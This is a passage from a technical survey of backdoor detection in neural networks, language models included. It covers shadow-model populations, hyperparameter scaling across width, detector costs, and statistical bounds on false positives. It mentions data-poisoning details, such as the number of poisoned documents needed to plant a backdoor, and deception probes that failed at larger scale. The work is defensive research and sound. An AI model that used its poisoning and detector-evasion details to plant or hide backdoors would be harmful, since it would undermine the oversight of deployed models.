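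| Test | Small model's accuracy | Reasoning text, no weights | rBridge |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 0.402 | 0.947 | 0.944 |
| Harder mathematics (MATH500) | 0.127 | 0.864 | 0.890 |
| Science questions (ARC-C) | 0.200 | 0.950 | 0.969 |
| Science and engineering (MMLU Pro) | 0.167 | 0.897 | 0.897 |
| Common sense (CQA) | 0.666 | 0.890 | 0.890 |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 0.260 | 0.655 | 0.652 |
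| Average | 0.304 | 0.867 | 0.874 |

Almost all of the improvement comes from the reasoning text, and the weights add little. On data points held out from the fit, the average error was 1.4 percentage points with rBridge and 3.7 with accuracy. But both models improve as they train, so any smooth measure of progress should predict well in this test. The test shows that rBridge is less noisy than accuracy, but not that it could tell two similar datasets apart at 13 billion parameters.

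Koh and colleagues also fitted the curve on one dataset and used it to predict the accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter model trained on another. The predictions ranked the two datasets correctly on all five tests. On four of them, the error was at most 1.4 percentage points, but on common-sense questions the curve predicted 54.3% and the model scored 44.6%. Anyone using the curve to predict whether the model would pass a 50% threshold on those questions would have been wrong, even though the ranking was right.

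A behavioural detector that counts harmful replies has the same weakness as an accuracy score. For a backdoor that rarely acts, like the one in Hu and colleagues' smallest model, the probability the model assigns to the attacker's command might be a more reliable sign. Builders can measure this probability in proxy models where they know the command, but a detector for unfamiliar backdoors would need a list of suspicious commands to check.

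### Making networks of different widths comparable

A network's width is the number of units in each hidden layer. A wider network trains differently under the same training settings. Each unit multiplies its $n$ inputs by weights and adds up the products. The weights start out random, so the products partly cancel and the typical size of the sum grows with $\sqrt n$. Initial weights proportional to $1/\sqrt n$ keep that size the same as width changes, and the usual initialisation already does this for hidden layers.

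Training updates don't cancel in the same way because they point in the direction of the inputs, so their effect on the sum grows with $n$. The maximal update parametrisation (μP) therefore divides the learning rate by the width when the optimiser is Adam, the standard choice for language models. When the width grows from 128 to 2,048, the initial weights become 4 times smaller and the learning rate 16 times smaller. *Robust Layerwise Scaling Rules by Proper Weight Decay Tuning* (2025) explains that this learning rate rule applies to weight matrices, while vector parameters keep their learning rate. μP also scales the output layer by a separate rule.

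Learning rate transfer means that the best learning rate on a narrow network is also the best on a wide one. *Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer* (Kosson, Welborn and colleagues, 2025) reports that the reasoning behind μP holds only briefly at the start of language-model training, and that weight decay keeps narrow and wide networks comparable after that. In the common version of Adam, each step shrinks the weights by the learning rate times a decay coefficient. If μP makes the learning rate 16 times smaller and the coefficient stays the same, the shrinkage also becomes 16 times weaker. Kosson and colleagues found that the learning rate transferred well when they raised the coefficient to keep the product the same, and poorly in longer runs when they didn't.

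Even this rule may not be enough. *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate* (2026) reports that, with the product held constant, the best learning rate still fell with width when wider models trained on proportionally more text. *Completed Hyperparameter Transfer across Modules, Width, Depth, Batch and Duration* (2025) proposes further rules for depth, batch size and training length. So there is good evidence against copying settings unchanged, but less agreement on how to adjust them.

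### σTransfer: scaling the prior too

*σTransfer* (Bergna, Ruiz Mazo and colleagues, 2026) extends μP from training to uncertainty estimates. It uses the Laplace approximation, which treats a network's trained weights as the centre of a bell-shaped distribution and calculates how much the predictions vary within it. The user must choose the prior precision $\lambda$. A small $\lambda$ lets the weights vary more and makes the predictions less certain. Finding a good value on a large network can take a lot of compute because it requires many trials.

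The same $\lambda$ has different effects at different widths. Suppose an output is a weighted sum of $d$ features of size about 1, and each weight has prior variance $1/\lambda$. The output's variance is then about $d/\lambda$, which is 16 times larger at width 2,048 than at width 128. σTransfer divides the prior variance of each output weight by $d$, so the output's variance is about $1/\lambda$ at every width. In general, it replaces $\lambda I$ with $\lambda S^{-1}$ in the formula for the uncertainty of the outputs,

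$$C=J\,(H+\lambda S^{-1})^{-1}J^{\top}.$$

$J$ describes how the outputs respond to the weights, $H$ is the curvature of the training loss, and $S$ contains a scale factor for each group of weights.

Bergna and colleagues trained small eight-layer GPT models at five widths from 128 to 2,048. For each of ten text classification tasks, they chose $\lambda$ on the narrowest model and reused it on the widest. The table compares this $\lambda$ with the value they would have chosen directly on the widest model. One bit is a factor of two.

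| Training | Prior | Average error in $\lambda$ | Average increase in test loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Standard | 2.65 bits | 0.013 |
| μP | Standard | 4.7 bits | 0.028 |
| μP | Scaled (σTransfer) | 0.65 bits | 0.0014 |

With σTransfer, the reused value was typically off by a factor of about 1.6, compared with more than 6 for the standard setup. Scaling the training but not the prior was worse than scaling neither, so correcting one setting can make things worse if another depends on it. Each combination of width and training method had only one pretraining run, and the increase in loss was small even in the worst case.

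The advantage was less clear on public models with 1 and 7 billion parameters, where depth increased along with width. Under the original selection criterion, the scaled setup had an average error of 0.15 bits over ten tasks, compared with 0.70 for the standard setup. Under a corrected criterion, both setups had an error of 0.56 bits on eight of those tasks.

Two other experiments come closer to detection. In one, Bergna and colleagues chose $\lambda$ on an image classifier of width 128 so that its uncertainty would separate handwritten digits from unfamiliar pictures. At width 4,096, which is 32 times larger, reusing that value with σTransfer gave an AUC of 0.950, the same as choosing $\lambda$ at that width. With the standard setup, the AUC was 0.741 with the reused value and 0.813 with a value chosen at the larger width.

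The other experiment used the narrow language model as a gate: the wide model answered a prompt only if the narrow model's uncertainty about it was below a threshold. With σTransfer, this gate rejected 87.6% of prompts from unfamiliar datasets, while a gate based on the wide model's own uncertainty rejected 98.0%. With the standard setup, the figures were 85.5% and 97.2%, so scaling the settings recovered little of what the narrow model missed. The size of the uncertainty scores also varied with width, and the threshold was always applied to the narrow model's scores, so the experiment provides no evidence that a threshold from the narrow model would work on the wide model's scores.

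### Which settings to scale in a labelled population

These experiments suggest the following choices for someone training narrow shadow models to stand in for a wide target:

| Training setting | Choice for the narrow shadow models |
|---|---|
| Initial weights | Scale with width |
| Learning rate | Scale with width; with Adam, use a higher rate in narrower models |
| Weight decay | Adjust together with the learning rate |
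| Repeats of each example | Match the target where possible |
| Poisoned documents | Match the number rather than the share |

The last row follows from Souly and colleagues' backdoor experiments. A builder who copied the share of poisoned text from the 13-billion-parameter model to the 600-million-parameter shadow model would include only about 12 poisoned documents, too few for the shadow model to learn the backdoor.

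A defender with little data has to choose between matching how often the target model saw each example and matching how many weight updates it made. MNTD's CIFAR-10 shadow models made as many updates as the targets, but they saw each picture 25 times as often. With as few passes over the data as the targets, they would have made only 40 updates and probably learned very little.

The very low learning rate that Wang and colleagues use to rank datasets is also a poor choice for shadow models. It works for ranking because a useful signal appears long before the model performs well. But a shadow model has to learn its backdoor, and it might not do so at such a low rate.

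The table remains an inference because these experiments measured loss, test accuracy and uncertainty, and none fitted a detector to a population of narrow models and tested it on wide ones. A detector's features may respond differently to the same settings. Lelle used the same training settings for adapters on both Qwen models. Scaling those settings might have brought the clean adapters' scores at the two sizes closer together, but it might not have reduced the random variation that hid the effect of poisoning at 7 billion parameters. A detector builder also rarely knows how someone else trained the target model, so there may be no settings to scale from.

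A direct test would fit the same detector to two labelled populations of narrow networks, one with settings copied from the wide targets and one with scaled settings. The experimenter would then compare the two fitted detectors on the wide models, using both AUC and the false positive rate at the original threshold. Without the population with scaled settings, a failure could be due to either the difference in width or the copied settings.

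## What a proxy population costs and how many large models are needed to check it

A test of that kind needs wide models as well as narrow ones, and the wide ones may cost more than everything else together. Suppose a builder trains $m$ shadow models at a cost of $s$ each, spends $f$ on fitting the detector, trains $n$ target-scale models at $t$ each to check it, and then inspects $N$ models at $v$ each. The total cost is

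$$C=ms+f+nt+Nv .$$

Papers on detectors tend to report the first two terms and the last. The term for the check, $nt$, is small if the target models are small, but $t$ can be more than a thousand times $s$ for a large target.

### When a population pays for itself

Xu and colleagues timed MNTD on handwritten digits, using an RTX 2080, a graphics card made for gaming computers. Each shadow model took about 12 seconds to train and the meta-classifier took 125 seconds. The preparation therefore took

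$$4096\times 12+125=49{,}277\ \text{seconds},$$

or about 14 hours, after which each verdict took 2.6 milliseconds. Neural Cleanse needs no shadow models, but it took 57 seconds for every model it inspected. MNTD becomes the faster of the two when

$$N>\frac{49{,}277}{57.21-0.0026}\approx 861 .$$

The break-even point is 67 models compared with STRIP, which took over 12 minutes per model, and 1,817 compared with Activation Clustering, which took 27 seconds per model.

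These figures exclude the 512 shadow models that Xu and colleagues trained for validation and the 512 targets they trained to test each type of trigger. If each of these models also took 12 seconds, the validation models and the targets for one trigger type add 3.4 hours and raise the break-even point against Neural Cleanse to about 1,080 models. The assumption is reasonable because the released code gives shadow models and targets about the same amount of training. Checking MNTD was quick only because its targets took almost as little time to train as its proxies.

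The builder also has to repeat the preparation for every task. A marketplace with 1,500 digit classifiers would recover the time spent on preparation, but not if each classifier did a different task. Using a smaller population of 256 shadow models, which Xu and colleagues found still gave good results, reduces the preparation to less than an hour, and the builder recovers that time after 56 models.

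MNTD-robust, the version designed to resist attackers who know the method, can lose this advantage. Its user draws a new random meta-classifier and tunes the queries again. If this takes about 125 seconds and the user repeats it for every model, MNTD-robust is slower than Neural Cleanse no matter how many models the user checks. It can save time only if the user checks at least three models with each random meta-classifier.

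Some other detectors take a long time to inspect each model. *T-Miner* (2021) describes one for text classifiers that needs 57 minutes of preparation for each vocabulary and then 14.1 minutes per model. Inspecting 1,000 models that share a vocabulary would take about 236 hours, including about one hour of preparation.

Larger proxies take much longer to train. According to Reese and colleagues, even TrojAI's simpler image classifiers took 5 to 10 hours each on an A100, a data-centre card much faster than the RTX 2080. Training a population of 4,096 would occupy one A100 for 2.3 to 4.7 years. Compared with a method that needs no population and takes a minute per model, a detector built on that population would save time only after 1.2 to 2.5 million inspections, although the other method would probably also take longer on networks of this size.

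The budget for a proxy population should also include models that are trained but not kept. TrojAI's datasets contain 19,264 models, but the programme had another 28,235 left over, which either missed its accuracy requirements or were surplus from bulk training. For one round on sentiment classification, it used 2,664 models and had 15,464 left over.

### Why proxies alone cannot settle the question

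Someone who wants to save money might try to skip the large models and train more small ones. König and colleagues argue that this can't work, and they express the reason as a question about cause and effect. Let $\psi$ be the target's training recipe, including its size, and let $a$ be a change to that recipe, such as planting a backdoor. If $y$ is the outcome of interest, the effect of the change is

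$$\tau(a,y;\psi)=\mathbb{E}[y(a)\mid\psi]-\mathbb{E}[y(\varnothing)\mid\psi],$$

where $\varnothing$ means no change. If $y$ is a detector's score, $\tau$ is the gap between the average scores of backdoored and clean models. A proxy recipe $\psi'$ is a valid substitute if $\tau(a,y;\psi')=\tau(a,y;\psi)$.

Training more proxies gives a more precise estimate of the left side of that equation. Because the builder decides which proxies get the backdoor, the experiment can also show that the backdoor caused the gap. But the experiment doesn't measure the right side. König and colleagues conclude that only additional experiments at a larger scale can verify that a result holds at that scale.

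Even an equal gap would not guarantee that a detector works. If all the scores rise together, $\tau$ stays the same but the old threshold no longer works. If the scores spread out, the ranking can also be wrong.

The best objection is that an effect can change predictably with model size. König and colleagues cite the developers of DeepSeek LLM, who accurately predicted the performance of a 67-billion-parameter model from proxies trained with 1,000 times less compute. A builder could likewise measure a detector's scores at several small model sizes and extrapolate to larger ones.

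Most successful predictions from small models to large ones concern pretraining loss, which changes smoothly with size. Predictions of benchmark scores have had mixed results. To learn that loss is predictable, researchers had to train large models and compare their losses with the predictions. Nobody appears to have made this comparison for detector scores.

Extrapolation also magnifies noise. Suppose a builder measures the average clean score at 1, 2 and 4 billion parameters, each with a standard error of $\sigma$, and fits a straight line against the logarithm of size. The target has 64 billion parameters, which is five doublings from the middle of the data. The standard error of the prediction is

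$$\sigma\sqrt{\frac13+\frac{5^2}{(-1)^2+0^2+1^2}}\approx 3.6\,\sigma ,$$

even if the true trend is perfectly straight. A bend above 4 billion parameters would add an error that these three points can't reveal.

Deception probes on four Gemma 3 models show that predictions from small models can be badly wrong for large ones. When researchers trained the probes on role-play and tested them on contradicted beliefs, the AUC was 0.797 at 1 billion parameters and 0.854 at 4 billion. A line through these two points predicts about 0.93 at 27 billion, but the actual AUC was 0.222. Adding the 12 billion result, 0.433, lowers the prediction to 0.42, which is still too high but correctly below chance.

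Testing a detector on proxies of several sizes is therefore more useful for rejecting it than for approving it. The builder can skip an expensive check on large models if the detector's scores already drift between 1 and 4 billion parameters, and has a reason to run one if they stay stable.

One TrojAI team kept the dataset and trigger type fixed and found that weight-based detectors became less accurate as the models grew. Reese and colleagues advise caution, because the architectures were not strictly comparable and because larger models also yield more features, so the detector needs more training examples. If the extra features do explain the drop, a larger target needs a larger proxy population as well as costlier models.

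### The price of a bound on false positives

How many large models does a check need? Suppose a detector's true false positive rate is $p$, and the builder tests it on $n$ clean models with a threshold fixed in advance. The chance of no false alarms is $(1-p)^n$. The highest rate that is still compatible with this result at 95% confidence makes that chance 5%, so

$$p_{\max}=1-0.05^{1/n},\qquad n\geq\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p_{\max})}.$$

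The table applies these formulas and prices the clean models at TrojAI's 5 to 10 hours each.

| Clean models, no false alarms | Upper bound on false positive rate | A100 hours to train them |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 5–10 |
| 4 | 53% | 20–40 |
| 13 | 21% | 65–130 |
| 29 | 10% | 145–290 |
| 59 | 5% | 295–590 |
| 299 | 1% | 1,495–2,990 |
| 2,995 | 0.1% | 14,975–29,950 |

Establishing a bound of 1% would take one A100 two to four months. That is more than 100 times as long as MNTD's entire preparation took on a slower card, even though the models are still small image classifiers.

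The published checks on language models are near the top of the table. Lelle tested the weight statistic on four clean 7B adapters and the behavioural detector on one. *Trigger in the Haystack*, a Microsoft scanner that reconstructs triggers in language models, did better. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that it caught 36 of 41 models with fixed-output backdoors and flagged none of 13 clean ones. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. These results are good, but they are compatible with a false positive rate of up to 21% and, by the same kind of calculation, a recall (the share of backdoored models caught) as low as 76%.

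Even a good detector can easily fail a strict check. A detector with a true false positive rate of exactly 1% would get through 299 clean models without a false alarm only 5% of the time, and one with a true rate of 0.1% would do so about 74% of the time. If one of the models sets off the detector, the builder needs 473 clean models in total, with no further alarms, to support the same 1% bound.

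The formula also holds for the common shortcut of setting the threshold at the highest score among $n$ clean models, even though this guarantees no false alarms on those models. The true false positive rate can exceed $p$ only if all $n$ scores fall below the level that a share $p$ of clean models exceeds, which again has probability $(1-p)^n$. The average false positive rate is $1/(n+1)$, because the next clean model is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all $n+1$ scores.

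With Lelle's four clean calibration adapters, that average is 20%. Khilar used the same rule to turn the token scores into a yes-or-no detector. For a Qwen model, the threshold was set using one clean model, so the average is 50%.

A count of false alarms leaves out how far apart the scores are, which can also be evidence. Khilar's backdoored models scored 2.2 to 12.3 times the threshold on SmolLM2, the model used to develop the method, 1.96 to 6.95 times on GPT-2, and 1.34 to 4.52 times on Qwen. A wide margin makes it more plausible that the threshold works, but turning the margin into a probability requires an assumption about how clean scores vary, and a handful of clean models is too few to test it.

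All these bounds assume that the clean models in the check are like those the user will inspect. Khilar's two false positives, for example, came from clean models trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate. Ten times as many clean models trained at the usual rate would not have exposed this problem.

### Rare backdoors

A false positive rate of 1% sounds low, but its practical meaning depends on how common backdoors are. If a share $\pi$ of models have one, and the detector has recall $r$ and false positive rate $p$, the share of flagged models that really are backdoored is

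$$\frac{\pi r}{\pi r+(1-\pi)p}.$$

Lelle notes that Hugging Face, a public model repository, hosts hundreds of thousands of adapters. Suppose a user scans 100,000 of them and 1 in 1,000 has a backdoor. This rate is invented, because nobody knows the real one. A detector with 85% recall and a 1% false positive rate would flag 85 of the 100 backdoored adapters and 999 of the 99,900 clean ones. Only about 8% of the 1,084 flagged adapters would have a backdoor. In a test set with equal numbers of clean and backdoored models, about 99% of the models the same detector flagged would have a backdoor.

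The false positive rate would have to be 0.085% for half of the flagged adapters to be backdoored. The builder would need to test 3,520 clean models without a false alarm to support a claim that the rate is this low. Training those models on one A100 would take two to four years at TrojAI's rate.

Following the first detector with a slower one takes less compute. The slower detector needs 57 seconds per model, so checking all 100,000 models would take 66 days, but checking only the 1,084 flagged ones would take 17 hours. If it had 90% recall, a 5% false positive rate and errors unrelated to the first detector's, about 60% of the models that both flagged would be backdoored. Reese and colleagues recommend exploring such combinations of defences that need little compute and defences that need more. However, the natural trojans they found in clean models could easily set off both detectors,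 and the second would then remove fewer false alarms than this calculation suggests.

### A few large models for recalibration

A builder who can train ten large models could make five clean and five backdoored. At TrojAI's rate, that takes 50 to 100 hours. If every backdoored model scores above every clean one, the result is unlikely to be chance, because a score unrelated to backdoors would produce it with probability 1 in 252. The builder can then set a new threshold at the highest clean score.

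The average false positive rate at that threshold is one in six, and the 95% bound is 45%. That may be enough for sorting a repository of models, but not for a buyer who has to accept or reject a single model.

TrojAI tried an even smaller calibration set. In some later rounds, it gave teams only one clean and one poisoned model, to test whether they could adapt a general method to a new kind of model. Most teams adapted their methods to the limited data. But a single clean model can't show how much clean models vary. Recalibration also can't fix a detector that ranks models as poorly as Lelle's weight statistic did at 7 billion parameters.

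### Adapters in place of full training

Adapters make it possible to train hundreds of models at the target's size. Lelle trained each adapter for 200 steps of 16 examples on a single DGX Spark, a desktop computer. Each example had at most 2,048 tokens, so each adapter processed at most 6.6 million. Training a 7-billion-parameter model from scratch with 20 tokens per parameter, as Souly and colleagues did, requires processing 140 billion tokens. The 299 clean adapters needed for a 1% bound would together process at most 2 billion tokens, about 1.4% of one full training run.

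Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues came closer to that standard than Lelle did. Each of their detectors passed all 50 clean test adapters, which gives an upper bound of 5.8% on the false-positive rate for adapters of the same kind on the same base model.

This kind of check directly addresses the problem of size if the user wants to inspect adapters. If the target is a fully trained model, the check raises a different doubt, because fine-tuning is standing in for training from scratch. König and colleagues call this a proxy treatment and warn that it can have a different effect even in a model of the right size. For example, privacy researchers often fine-tune a model on several passes over private text to measure how much of the text it reveals. This overestimates the leakage from ordinary pretraining, in which a model usually sees each text once and tends to forget what it saw early on.

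TrojAI found that fine-tuned backdoors can also be misleadingly easy to detect. Testing 299 clean adapters for one base model can support a bound for that model, but it provides little evidence about other base models.

### Shared model collections

If somebody publishes the models, many groups can share the cost of a check. *TRIGS* (2023) notes that most earlier research on trojan defences used private collections, usually with few models. The public image classifiers covered at most 200 classes and included few vision transformers, and those from TrojAI used synthetic images. *TRIGS* therefore added a collection of vision transformers trained on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet.

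TrojAI's collection is much larger but still has few large models. Only 194 of its 19,264 models are from the rounds on large language models, and the biggest of these have 9 billion parameters. One of these rounds had 136 test models. If about half were clean, as in the collection overall, a detector with no false alarms on the clean models would have an upper bound of about 4% on its false-alarm rate. Most individual groups don't have the resources to get a bound that low.

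A public collection of models becomes less informative as builders tune their detectors to it. TrojAI therefore published only its training models and ran submissions on hidden test and holdout sets. In one image classification round, a team's early detectors did very well on the public models but poorly on the hidden ones. A later version did better on the hidden models and worse on the public ones. The evaluators also checked whether teams had learned the test set through repeated submissions, but in the cases they examined, detectors performed similarly on the test and holdout sets.

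Testing detectors on hidden models can't protect against a collection that is too narrow. When the evaluators ran detectors from three image classification rounds on models from the other rounds, many did well only on the round they were built for, although one team's later detectors carried over better. For the last of these rounds, the evaluators estimated that the settings they could vary allowed about 900 million different models, and they had about 300 to analyse.

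The selection of models can also make false positives look rarer than they are. TrojAI left out models that missed its accuracy requirements, partly because detectors often mistook ordinary classification errors for trojans. This made the collection a cleaner test of trojan detection, but a public repository has no such filter. A bound on the false positive rate from the collection therefore applies to well-trained clean models, and the rate could be higher in a repository with many poorly trained ones.
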